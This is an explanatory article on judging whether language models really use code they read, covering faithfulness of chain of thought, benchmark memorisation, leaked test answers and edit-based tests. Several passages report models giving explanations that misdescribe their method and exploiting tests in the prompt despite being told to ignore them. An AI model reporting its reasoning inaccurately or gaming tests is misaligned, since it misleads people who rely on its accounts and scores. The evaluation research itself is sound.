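# How to tell whether a language model uses the code it reads when its visible reasoning does not explain its accuracy

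## What does it mean for a model to use the code it has read?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing and source code, that produces text one small piece at a time. People often put code in the prompt, the text they give the model to work from. This might be a function they want explained, a file with a bug, or a program that bears on some question. A model often answers more questions correctly when the prompt includes the code. It may have worked out what the code does and answered accordingly, but it may also have taken its answer from a variable name, recalled it from training, or done better for reasons that have little to do with the program. The explanation it writes next to its answer does not always show which of these happened.

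Output prediction is the cleanest setting for studying the problem. The model sees a program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. CRUXEval, the main early benchmark for the task, consists of 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends the task to larger programs. The best-performing model in that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning set to high, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. With reasoning at the provider's minimal setting, the same model still got 46.2% of the shorter runs right. Those answers come with little or no written working to inspect, so finding out how the model reached them requires some other kind of evidence.

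### From prompt to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, notes that one version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. When a layer revises the vector at one position, it can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

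When the model writes its answer, it can use what it learned in training, which is stored in its fixed parameters, and all the text so far, including the code, the question and any reasoning it has written. The model's design doesn't require the answer to depend on that reasoning, because the model can still read the code directly.

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Users of commercial systems may not see all of this text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small test on human-rights cases, used OpenAI models whose raw chain of thought the company never exposes. Users may get a short summary instead, and in this test the summary was empty in 7 to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt setting. A summary that omits the code is therefore weak evidence about whether the model used it.

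Researchers often examine a model's activations with a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal representations. For a model reading code, that property might be the running sum inside a loop. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it.

In activation patching, researchers overwrite some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method in detail. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" switches to "Paris" when its activation at a single layer and position is replaced with one from a prompt about the Eiffel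 Tower.

### A function with a misleading name

Consider a short Python function:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            result += n
    return result
```

The function's name suggests a plain sum, but the test inside the loop makes it add only even numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 2 + 4 = 6, while a plain sum would give 10. If someone changes the test from even to odd (`n % 2 == 1`), the function returns 1 + 3 = 4.

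One reader might follow the logic and ignore the names, while another might assume the function's name describes it accurately and never read the loop.

| Version of the code | Program returns on [1, 2, 3, 4] | Reader of the logic answers | Reader of the name answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total`, adds even numbers | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| `total`, adds odd numbers | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Renamed `f`, adds even numbers | 6 | 6 | no cue, so a guess |

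Swapping even for odd is a behaviour-changing edit because it alters the output in a known way. Renaming the function is a behaviour-preserving edit because it changes the text but not the outputs. The choice of input also matters. Both readers answer 6 on the list [2, 4], so an experimenter couldn't use that list to tell them apart.

Researchers have built tests on the same contrast. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the meaning carried by code's structure and the meaning carried by its human-readable names. In one manipulation, they name a summing function `compute_max`. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) redefine the symbols used in code. If the prompt defines "+" as subtraction, a model that follows the supplied rule answers 0 to 2 + 2, while one that goes by habit answers 4.

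Real models probably use both the code's logic and its names. Le and colleagues found that changing only the names usually lowers models' accuracy at predicting output, which would not happen if they read the logic perfectly. But the models still got most answers right, which would be hard to explain if they read only the names.

### The gain, and what it leaves open

The usual starting point is a difference between two scores. The gain is the model's accuracy with the code in the prompt minus its accuracy without it, on the same questions:

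$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with code}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without code}}$$

A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the code and 70 with it has gained 30 percentage points. This gain is a net figure, so the code may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, answers changed in both directions in a different comparison, between shorter and longer inputs to the same programs. Accuracy fell by about 16 points across 2,397 matched pairs, with 528 answers going from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right.

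The larger difficulty is that very different ways of reading can produce the same gain. Suppose a test has 100 functions, of which 70 do exactly what their names suggest and 30, like `total`, do not. Suppose also that the question states only the input, so the model sees a function's name only when it sees the code, and that without the code it gets nothing right. A model that reads only the names will then score 70, for a gain of 70 points. A model that executes every program but makes mistakes on 30 of them will have the same gain. The two models make mistakes on different functions, since the name reader fails on exactly the misnamed ones, but the gain averages over all 100 functions and doesn't show this difference.

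When most people see a gain, they want to know whether the model made causal use of the program. A model makes causal use of a program when its answer depends on what the program does, so that changing the program's behaviour changes the answer to match. If the test in `total` changes from even to odd, for example, the answer must change from 6 to 4. A change from 6 to 7 would show only that the edit affected the answer somehow.

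Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw a related distinction for brains and machines generally. An internal state can carry information that is useful for the task, in a format that later stages can process, without any later stage using it. With code, even a causal effect from part of the text isn't enough. The word `total` helps cause the name reader's answer of 10, but a model uses the code only if the effect comes from the program's behaviour.

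### Rival explanations of a gain

Silent execution is the explanation that would make the natural reading correct. The model works through the loop in its activations and writes none of it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) uses the term "invisible reasoning" for this general kind of consequential computation, which leaves no interpretable trace in the output. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for it on code. In short Python programs, they could typically read the correct answer from the activations several layers before the model's own remaining layers could decode it.

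The model may instead rely on surface cues, meaning names, comments and familiar-looking patterns. Function names seem to matter a good deal. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) replaced one identifier at a time and found that models' summaries of the code suffered most when the function name was replaced, even though it appeared only about once per snippet. This result doesn't transfer directly to predicting an output, because a name is more legitimate evidence when summarising code.

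Memory is a third possibility. A model may have been trained on the program, perhaps together with its usual test inputs and their results, and the code in the prompt may simply trigger recall. Le and colleagues gave models existing benchmark programs with new inputs, and the models occasionally returned the output for the original input. A model that relies on recall in this way would score very well on the published benchmark.

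Code also makes the prompt longer, which can by itself raise accuracy. Each extra token adds a column of activations in which the model can do more computation before it answers. Even filler tokens, such as dots or counting, can help, though they have no relevant content. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% when they put the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. They don't attribute the whole rise to extra computation, since inserted tokens also shift positions and change what the model attends to. Still, the result suggests that some of the gain from adding code to a prompt might not depend on the code's content.

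The last candidate is a change of format. Code in the prompt may lead a model to give a bare number instead of a paragraph, and an automatic grader may accept the number but reject the paragraph. The same experiments include a case in the opposite direction. Some fillers made of ordinary words reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to near zero, and the drop coincided with a switch from short answers to long outputs. The drop therefore seems to reflect the change of format rather than a lost ability to multiply.

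Several of these five explanations can be true at once. A 30-point gain could come partly from execution, partly from naming and partly from format, in proportions that differ from question to question. Of the five, only silent execution counts as causal use, though a model can also execute a program openly in its visible reasoning.

### Two routes to the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which the prompt (P) can affect the answer (A). In the first, P → C → A, the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought (C). For example, the model reads `total`, writes "2 and 4 are even, and 2 + 4 = 6", and takes the 6 from that sentence. In the second, P → A, the model draws on the code directly when it produces the answer, and it answers 6 regardless of what the reasoning contains.

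Jia and colleagues call the direct route a shortcut and treat it as a failure. That is fair in their motivating case, where a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. With code, the direct route is less clearly a failure, because silent execution also takes it and is a proper use of the program. The written route can also include a bad guess, as when a model writes "the function is called total, so the answer is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10".

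It is also hard to tell the routes apart by reading the reasoning. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, pointed out that a single internal process might produce both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning would then match the answer without affecting it.

This is why Jia and colleagues require three separate properties of a faithful chain of thought:

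- It is sufficient if the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, $H(A \mid C)$ is low, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- It is complete if the prompt tells an observer almost nothing more about the answer once they have the reasoning: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I$ is the information that one thing provides about another.
- It is necessary if altering the reasoning alters the answer.

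The sentence "2 and 4 are even, and 2 + 4 = 6" is sufficient to reach the answer 6, whether or not the model had already settled on 6 before writing it. But reading transcripts can't establish that the sentence was necessary. To test that, someone has to change the 6 to an 8 and see whether the model's answer becomes 8.

### Why written reasoning passes for an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

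People easily confuse the two properties. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model states Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 for the third side, adds up the sides and reports 30. If a good pupil wrote this, we would normally take it as a record of how the pupil reached the answer, and researchers often read a model's working the same way. Barez and colleagues estimate that, of 1,000 recent papers built around chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way of making the model interpretable. The share was higher among papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42), though these samples are small.

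A model can describe a different method from the one it used to reach an answer. Researchers who analyzed the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with features for exact addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

Visible reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as well as findings that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A strong model may well not need written reasoning for a list of four numbers, but it very likely does for a loop that runs a thousand times.

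Researchers disagree about whether faithful reasoning must also be correct. Barez and colleagues require the steps to be sound, to causally affect the conclusion, and to leave out nothing relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude correctness, since an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as accurate as an explanation of a right one. Their definition is more practical for studying code use. A model that writes "it is called total, so I added everything" and answers 10 has made a mistake, but it has accurately reported the source of that mistake, which is useful to an investigator. If it writes only "1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10" and takes its answer from that line, the reasoning affects the answer but omits what the investigator most wants to know, that the model added the numbers because of the name.

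### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Comparing the model's answers with and without the code tests whether the code mattered at all. A gain in accuracy too large to be chance shows that it did, even if only the length of the text mattered.

Testing whether the program's logic matters requires changing the code's behaviour while keeping the code in the prompt. If the model answers 6 for the even version of `total` and 4 for the odd version, and is similarly accurate across many such function pairs, then names, memory, length and format are poor explanations for its accuracy, because the edit barely changes them.

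Did the written reasoning carry the logic to the answer? That takes an edit to the reasoning itself, with the program left alone.

Nearly every combination of answers to these questions is possible. If a model says 10 for both versions of `total` but has no idea what to say without the code, the code affected its answer but the logic did not. If it says 6 for the first version and 4 for the second when told to answer at once, it followed the logic without any written reasoning. Much of the confusion comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. A model may run the loop silently, so reasoning that never mentions the function doesn't show that the model ignored it. A model may also have the answer before it starts writing a line-by-line trace of the loop, so the trace doesn't show that the answer came from it.

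## What besides the program's logic could raise accuracy?

Researchers test a rival explanation with a control, a prompt that keeps the suspected cause but removes the program's logic. If a model does just as well with a page of irrelevant text as with the code, the length of the prompt was enough to produce the gain. Most controls test only one explanation. To check whether the model relies on names, researchers have to edit the program itself, but they can check for memory, leaked answers, extra text and the effects of code format without changing the program's text.

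### Remembering the answer

The best-documented case of memorization involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model normally receives the bug report and the project's whole codebase, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes the project's tests. The projects and the human-written fixes are public, so a model may well have seen both in training.

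In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a project's name and the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The codebases had about 760 Python files on average, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file path in the real fix. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 60%.

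Some of this accuracy comes from fair inference. About 27% of the issues revealed the file, though o3 still scored 70% on the others. A programmer who knows scikit-learn could also guess that a complaint about `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV` involves a file in the `linear_model` folder. The 76% therefore means little without a comparison to accuracy on problems the models are less likely to have memorised. Liang and colleagues collected 217 more recent issues from the same projects and 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. Accuracy was lower on both sets, and the highest reported score on the outside projects was 53%.

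The exact figures are a little uncertain because the paper's text and chart disagree. For the recent issues, the text gives a range of 50 to 68% and the chart shows 43 to 59%. The chart also shows two models slightly above 53% on the outside projects. The disagreement affects the paper's argument that models remember the 12 projects in general as well as particular issues. On the chart's figures, recent issues from the 12 projects were about as hard as issues from elsewhere, so general familiarity with those projects would explain little. The evidence for memory of particular issues is stronger, because both sets of figures show accuracy dropping from old issues to new ones within the same projects.

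In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the recent issues. Two programmers who fix the same bug will often write similar lines, but that should be equally true of new and old bugs.

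OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or specific details of the task text, for at least some problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. This kind of questioning shows that a model remembers benchmark material, but not how often it relies on that memory in ordinary work.

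One of OpenAI's examples does come from ordinary work. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The chain of thought happened to reveal where the answer came from, because in it the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

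Badly written tests make this problem worse, because a model that remembers the human fix can satisfy a requirement it was never told about. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but cites an earlier, lower estimate of 5 to 10% errors.

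A model's memory of its training data can shrink or inflate the accuracy it gains from seeing the code. The gain shrinks when the question alone triggers recall, because the model then does well without the code. Suppose a model names the right file 76% of the time without the codebase and 90% of the time with it. The gain is only 14 points, though the same model might depend heavily on the codebase for a bug it had never seen. Memory inflates the gain when the code itself triggers recall. Testing the model without the code won't detect this, so researchers need programs of similar difficulty written after the model's training data ends, or familiar programs with new inputs.

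### Answers already in the prompt

Even if a model hasn't memorized a program's output, it may find that output in the tests, comments or logged results that often accompany real code. For example, if the file that defines `total` also contains the line `assert total([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6`, a model can copy the 6 without reading the loop.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, measured how much seeing the tests helps models with a related task, writing a program from a description. They used 148 hard problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks. Given only the description, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that passed every test on 24.3% of first attempts. With the tests in the prompt, it succeeded on 50.7%. The other four models tested gained between 20 and 31 percentage points.

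Little of this looks like simple copying. In two tasks, the models used the tests to fill in requirements that the descriptions had left unclear. One description asked for data from a URL or a "local file", which the models treated as an ordinary path such as `/home/user/data`. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw the tests wrote code to match. In the other task, the models got the exact wording of an error message from the tests.

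Ben Sghaier and colleagues also showed the models only half of the tests and graded their programs on the full set. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then scored 41.2%, keeping about 17 of its 26 extra points. A program that merely stored the visible answers would usually fail the hidden tests, so most of the benefit came from information that also helped on those tests. However, OpenCoder-8B solved one problem when it saw half of the tests and failed it when it saw them all, apparently because it had copied an empty dictionary from one of the extra tests into its program. The researchers inspected only about 30 problems by hand, so nobody knows how common such copying is.

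The distinction between copying and learning the requirements matters more for judging a programmer than for judging whether a model followed a program's logic. If a model predicts the output of `total` correctly because nearby tests show that odd numbers don't count, its inference is reasonable, but it still may not have read the loop.

Telling the model to ignore the tests is not an adequate control. When the prompt forbade their use, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B still scored 50.0%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 rose slightly, from 54.7% to 56.8%. The instruction did make Phi-4's programs more similar to the ones it had written without seeing any tests, from 50 to 64 on a 100-point measure of code similarity. Someone who only read the programs might have concluded that Phi-4 had obeyed, but its score was still more than double what it had been without the tests.

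Removing the answers is safer. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes each project's version history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. For output prediction, an experimenter can strip out tests, comments and recorded results and measure the gain again. If the model legitimately needs information from the tests, the experimenter can keep them but ask about an input whose output they don't reveal.

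### More text, relevant or not

Researchers can control for the extra length that code adds to a prompt by adding text that resembles the useful material but concerns something else. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in a difficult prediction task. The model receives two complete machine-learning programs written for the same problem, such as grading essays or telling icebergs from ships in radar images. It must predict which one will score better on the test data without running either, so a random guess is right half the time. Zheng and colleagues assembled 18,438 such pairs from 895 programs for 26 problems.

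The model can also receive a report about the data. GPT-5.1 writes a script that measures the dataset, a human expert checks that the script ran without errors, and GPT-5.1 then writes up the results in prose. For example, if only 8.5% of examples belong to one class, the report includes a warning that plain accuracy would be a poor way to score a program.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
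| A rule that the more complex program wins | 50.8% |
| Task description and both programs | 56.7% |
| The same, plus irrelevant context | 56.8% |
| The same, plus statistics about the right dataset | 59.0% |
| The same, plus the written report on the right dataset | 61.3% |

Adding irrelevant context to the code raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding the matching report raised it by 4.6. Extra length is therefore a poor explanation for the report's benefit, but it isn't quite ruled out. The model is instructed to give the code and the data analysis equal importance, so an analysis of the wrong dataset could mislead it on some pairs and offset a benefit from extra length on others. Adding a condition with meaningless filler would help separate the two effects.

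The large number of pairs also makes the figures look more precise than they are. Each program can appear in as many as 49 pairs, so a single misjudged program can produce dozens of wrong answers. The 4.5-point gap between the matching report and the irrelevant context is probably real, but the 2.3-point gap between the report and the bare statistics is less certain.

Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that the models find useful signals "through genuine reasoning rather than heuristics". Their evidence in the main results is that the models beat both random guessing and the complexity rule. But that rule is barely better than random guessing, and other shortcuts could work much better. Suppose one program uses LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, and the other uses a large neural network. A model might read in the report that the dataset is small and choose LightGBM,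 since large networks often do badly with little data. This choice is sensible, and it resembles the paper's showcase example, in which the model preferred LightGBM and human judges preferred the network. But the model needs little more from each program to make it than the line that imports the library.

The reports make this shortcut easier. Each one has a section on what the data implies for model design, and the published sample, which is about matching phrases from patents, names general approaches that should score well. GPT-5.1 was instructed not to recommend a specific model, but a general hint might be enough for the shortcut to work. The irrelevant-context control shows that the report's content matters and has to fit the problem. It can't show which part of the code the model used, because the two programs are the same in every condition.

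Some of the paper's other results support its conclusion. When both programs used the same type of algorithm, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 60.7% of the time, close to its 62.8% on pairs with different algorithms. A model that only matched the names of methods to hints in the report should score close to 50% on the same-algorithm pairs, so DeepSeek must have used some finer difference between the programs. That difference could be in their logic or in a detail such as the size of a pretrained network, which often appears in the network's name.

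Results on individual problems, however, suggest that the models may rely on a rule of thumb. DeepSeek was right on 76.4% of pairs for the patent problem but only 38.7% for a problem about predicting types of forest cover, where GPT-5.1 scored 42.7%. Random guessing should score about 50%. A much lower score suggests that a model consistently prefers the wrong programs, as it would if it applied a rule of thumb to a dataset where the rule fails. But the forest problem had only 24 programs, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

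Writing out its reasoning before answering also raised the model's accuracy, from 55.9% to 61.3% on a smaller set of 2,292 pairs. Leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy about as much as leaving out the report did. But a model can reason at length about an import line, so this result doesn't show that it followed the code either.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could replace each program with a short label, such as "LightGBM with five-fold validation", and keep the report. If accuracy stayed near 61%, the rest of the code would have contributed almost nothing. If it fell back towards 50%, there would be much stronger evidence that the models read the programs closely. Zheng and colleagues do not report this test or one with renamed code.

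### Code as a format

Code might also help because of the way it sets out a problem. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* with questions about rules, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. They had a model rewrite each question as code, with variables for the important facts, an `if` statement for each condition, and the original wording as comments. The model then read the code, which was never run, and answered in ordinary language.

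Code versions did better than plain text in 11 of 15 comparisons across three models. The largest improvement was on a set of logic puzzles, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure, but the same model lost 8 points on another dataset. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the study's method is more useful than its scores.

To find out which ingredients mattered, Puerto and colleagues spoiled them one at a time and measured how many points GPT-3.5 lost compared with the full code version:

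| Change to the code version | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Translate the code back into plain English | 1.4 to 5.4 |
| Replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones | 1.6 to 6.6 |
| Replace the code with unrelated code, keeping the comments | 2.7 to 9.8 |
| Delete the comments that hold the original text | 5.2 to 16.7 |

Deleting the comments lowered performance more than any other change on three of the four datasets where Puerto and colleagues tried it, so much of the information the model needed was evidently in the English text. Using unrelated code also lowered performance, which suggests that the content of the code mattered too. Puerto and colleagues conclude that the code has to represent the problem.

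Format may also explain much of the gain in their results. On the easiest set of puzzles, the proper code version beat plain text by 15.4 points, and substituting unrelated code removed only 7.4 points of that gain. About half of the improvement therefore seems to have remained when the code had nothing to do with the question, though this estimate is rough because the researchers ran each of these changes only once. Anyone who had compared only the proper code version with plain text would probably have credited the program's content with the whole gain.

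### When something else runs the code

Many AI systems can write a program and have a Python interpreter run it and return the result. Any gain in accuracy from using code may then come from the interpreter running the program. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, string matching and route planning, and had the models answer in three ways.

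In the first condition, the prompt forbade code and the model reasoned in ordinary language, with 17.2% accuracy. In another, the model wrote a Python program and simulated running it in text to reach an answer, with 17.4% accuracy. In the last condition, Python ran those same programs, and accuracy was 48.8%.

For these models, nearly all the benefit of code came from having a reliable machine to run it. Running the code raised accuracy by 31.6 points over natural-language reasoning, while having the model simulate it added only 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). In 33.1% of cases, running the program in Python gave the right answer but the model got it wrong when simulating the same program. The reverse happened in only 1.6% of cases.

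Someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake a model that runs the program with a tool for one that understands programs well. As a control, the experimenter can keep the program fixed and change what executes it. With a commercial system, the experimenter may have to switch off the tools or check the logs to make sure the model ran nothing.

The reason simulation added so little is less clear. The models may have tried to follow their programs and made mistakes. Or they may have ignored the programs and answered straight from the question, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge is possible. In either case, the two language-based scores would be similar.

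All three conditions scored zero on ten of the benchmark's 40 tasks, even with Python running the code. At least some of these tasks were routine, such as sorting, which suggests a problem with how the questions or answers were set up. These tasks can't have created the advantage for Python, since the conditions all scored the same on them.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The six in the main experiment included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are far weaker than today's best. GPT-5.6 Sol scores high on output prediction, so a current model might well gain from simulating a program. Tong and colleagues tried two stronger models on a set of 350 problems, but their percentages leave out some attempts, apparently because the grader couldn't read the answers. The table gives the published figures and a recalculation that counts every missing answer as wrong.

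| Model and scoring | Ordinary language | Simulated code | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, as published | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4, missing answers wrong | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as published | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, missing answers wrong | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

GPT-5.4 fits the earlier pattern under either scoring method. In the published figures, simulating code seems to raise Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points, but those figures cover only 158 of the 350 simulated attempts. If the missing answers count as wrong, simulation instead lowers the model's accuracy by 17 points. Neither figure is trustworthy, because the first compares different sets of problems and the second may count correct answers in the wrong format as mistakes. A change of format can therefore reverse the apparent effect of code, which is a good reason to report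 how many answers the grader rejected in each condition.

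## Does the answer follow the program when the program is edited?

Editing the program can help distinguish a model that works through the loop from one that relies on the function's name, which prompt controls can't do because they leave the program unchanged. A model that uses the logic should keep its answer when an edit preserves the program's behaviour and switch to the new correct answer when an edit changes that behaviour.

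In symbols, let $P(x)$ be what program $P$ returns on input $x$, and let $M(P, x)$ be the model's answer. If $P'$ is a behaviour-preserving edit of $P$ and $P''$ is a behaviour-changing one, the model should satisfy

$$M(P, x) = M(P', x) = P(x) \quad \text{and} \quad M(P'', x) = P''(x) \neq P(x).$$

### Why a model has to pass both tests

Suppose the running example has an honest name, `sum_even`, and the input is still [1, 2, 3, 4]. Here is the inside of its loop in three versions:

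```python
# Original: returns 6
if n % 2 == 0:
    result += n

# Behaviour-preserving edit: still returns 6
if n % 2 == 1:
    continue
result += n

# Behaviour-changing edit: returns 4
if n % 2 == 1:
    result += n
```

The word `continue` makes Python skip to the next number, so the middle version skips odd numbers and adds the rest.

Two hypothetical readers never work through the loop. One assumes the function does what its name says. The other looks only at the digit after `==`, taking 0 to mean "adds the even numbers" and 1 to mean "adds the odd numbers".

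| Version | Program returns | Reader of the logic | Reader of the name | Reader of the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Behaviour-preserving edit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Behaviour-changing edit | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The name reader passes the behaviour-preserving test because the name never changes, and the digit reader passes the behaviour-changing test because the digit happens to change along with the behaviour. Only the logic reader gets all three right. A more complex shortcut might pass both tests, so an experimenter needs many programs and several kinds of edit.

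Like the gain, an average score after an edit is a net figure, so answers that become right can offset answers that become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) covers models that write checks for hardware designs. Renaming raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 9.8 percentage points, yet the model failed on 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right. Adding redundant parentheses made it fail on 27.0% of them. Some answers might have changed on a second run without any edit, so a careful experiment also repeats the unedited question.

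### Right answers with wrong explanations

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) edited programs and had experts grade the models' explanations. They tested seven open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The grading used 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. Each model had to predict a program's output and explain its prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the researchers usually told the model so and let it try again, for up to five rounds.

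Experts then graded every explanation that had led to a correct answer, without knowing which model wrote it. They counted the reasoning as flawed if it did not correctly describe how the program got from the input to the output. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 55.1% for Llama 3.2, 50.0% for Mistral and 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The paper gives a range of 10 to 50% for models trained on code, but the newer Qwen3-Coder falls outside it at 3.0%. The share was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which answered 97.5% and 100% of the problems correctly.

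A model can give a right answer with a bad explanation. The function `isAcronym` checks whether a string matches the first letters of a list of words. Given the string "a" and the words "an" and "apple", it returns False because the first letters spell "aa". CodeGemma correctly answered False but said that the acronym was "an apple". With only two possible answers, a model will often be right by luck.

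The grading may also have missed some flawed reasoning. On the same problem, GraniteCode first answered True. After being told this was wrong, it switched to False, the only other option, and explained that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an". In another problem, Llama 3.2 counted two whole numbers from 1 to 3 and four from 5 to 8, and gave the total as 7. The paper presents both explanations as sound. The true share of flawed reasoning could therefore be higher than reported, at least among answers that models corrected after feedback.

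Other research has also found flawed reasoning alongside correct answers. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, examined Qwen2.5-7B's explanations for problems that it had answered correctly on every attempt. In 28.7% of cases, the explanation for the original program contained an unsupported or invented step. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that models often give flawed reasoning when they correctly judge whether code has a security flaw.

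A model may execute a program silently, so a flawed explanation doesn't prove that it ignored the code. Nor does a sound explanation prove that it used the code, because a model that saw a contest problem in training may well have seen a correct explanation of the solution.

### Five rewrites and a suspicious pattern

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then made five kinds of behaviour-preserving edit to the LiveCodeBench programs and to CRUXEval. Applied to `total`, they would look like this:

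- Renaming a variable, such as `result`, to a random string like `uoWIfiQc`.
- Mirroring a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`.
- Negating the condition and swapping what happens in the "if" and "else" branches.
- Turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop with a counter.
- Partly unrolling the loop, which means running it one or two times fewer and writing out the last steps separately below it.

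The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs for which three of the models predicted the right output.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Variable renamed | 76.6% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Comparison mirrored | 58.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Branches swapped | 50.7% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| `for` loop to `while` loop | 49.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
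| Loop partly unrolled | 18.4% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

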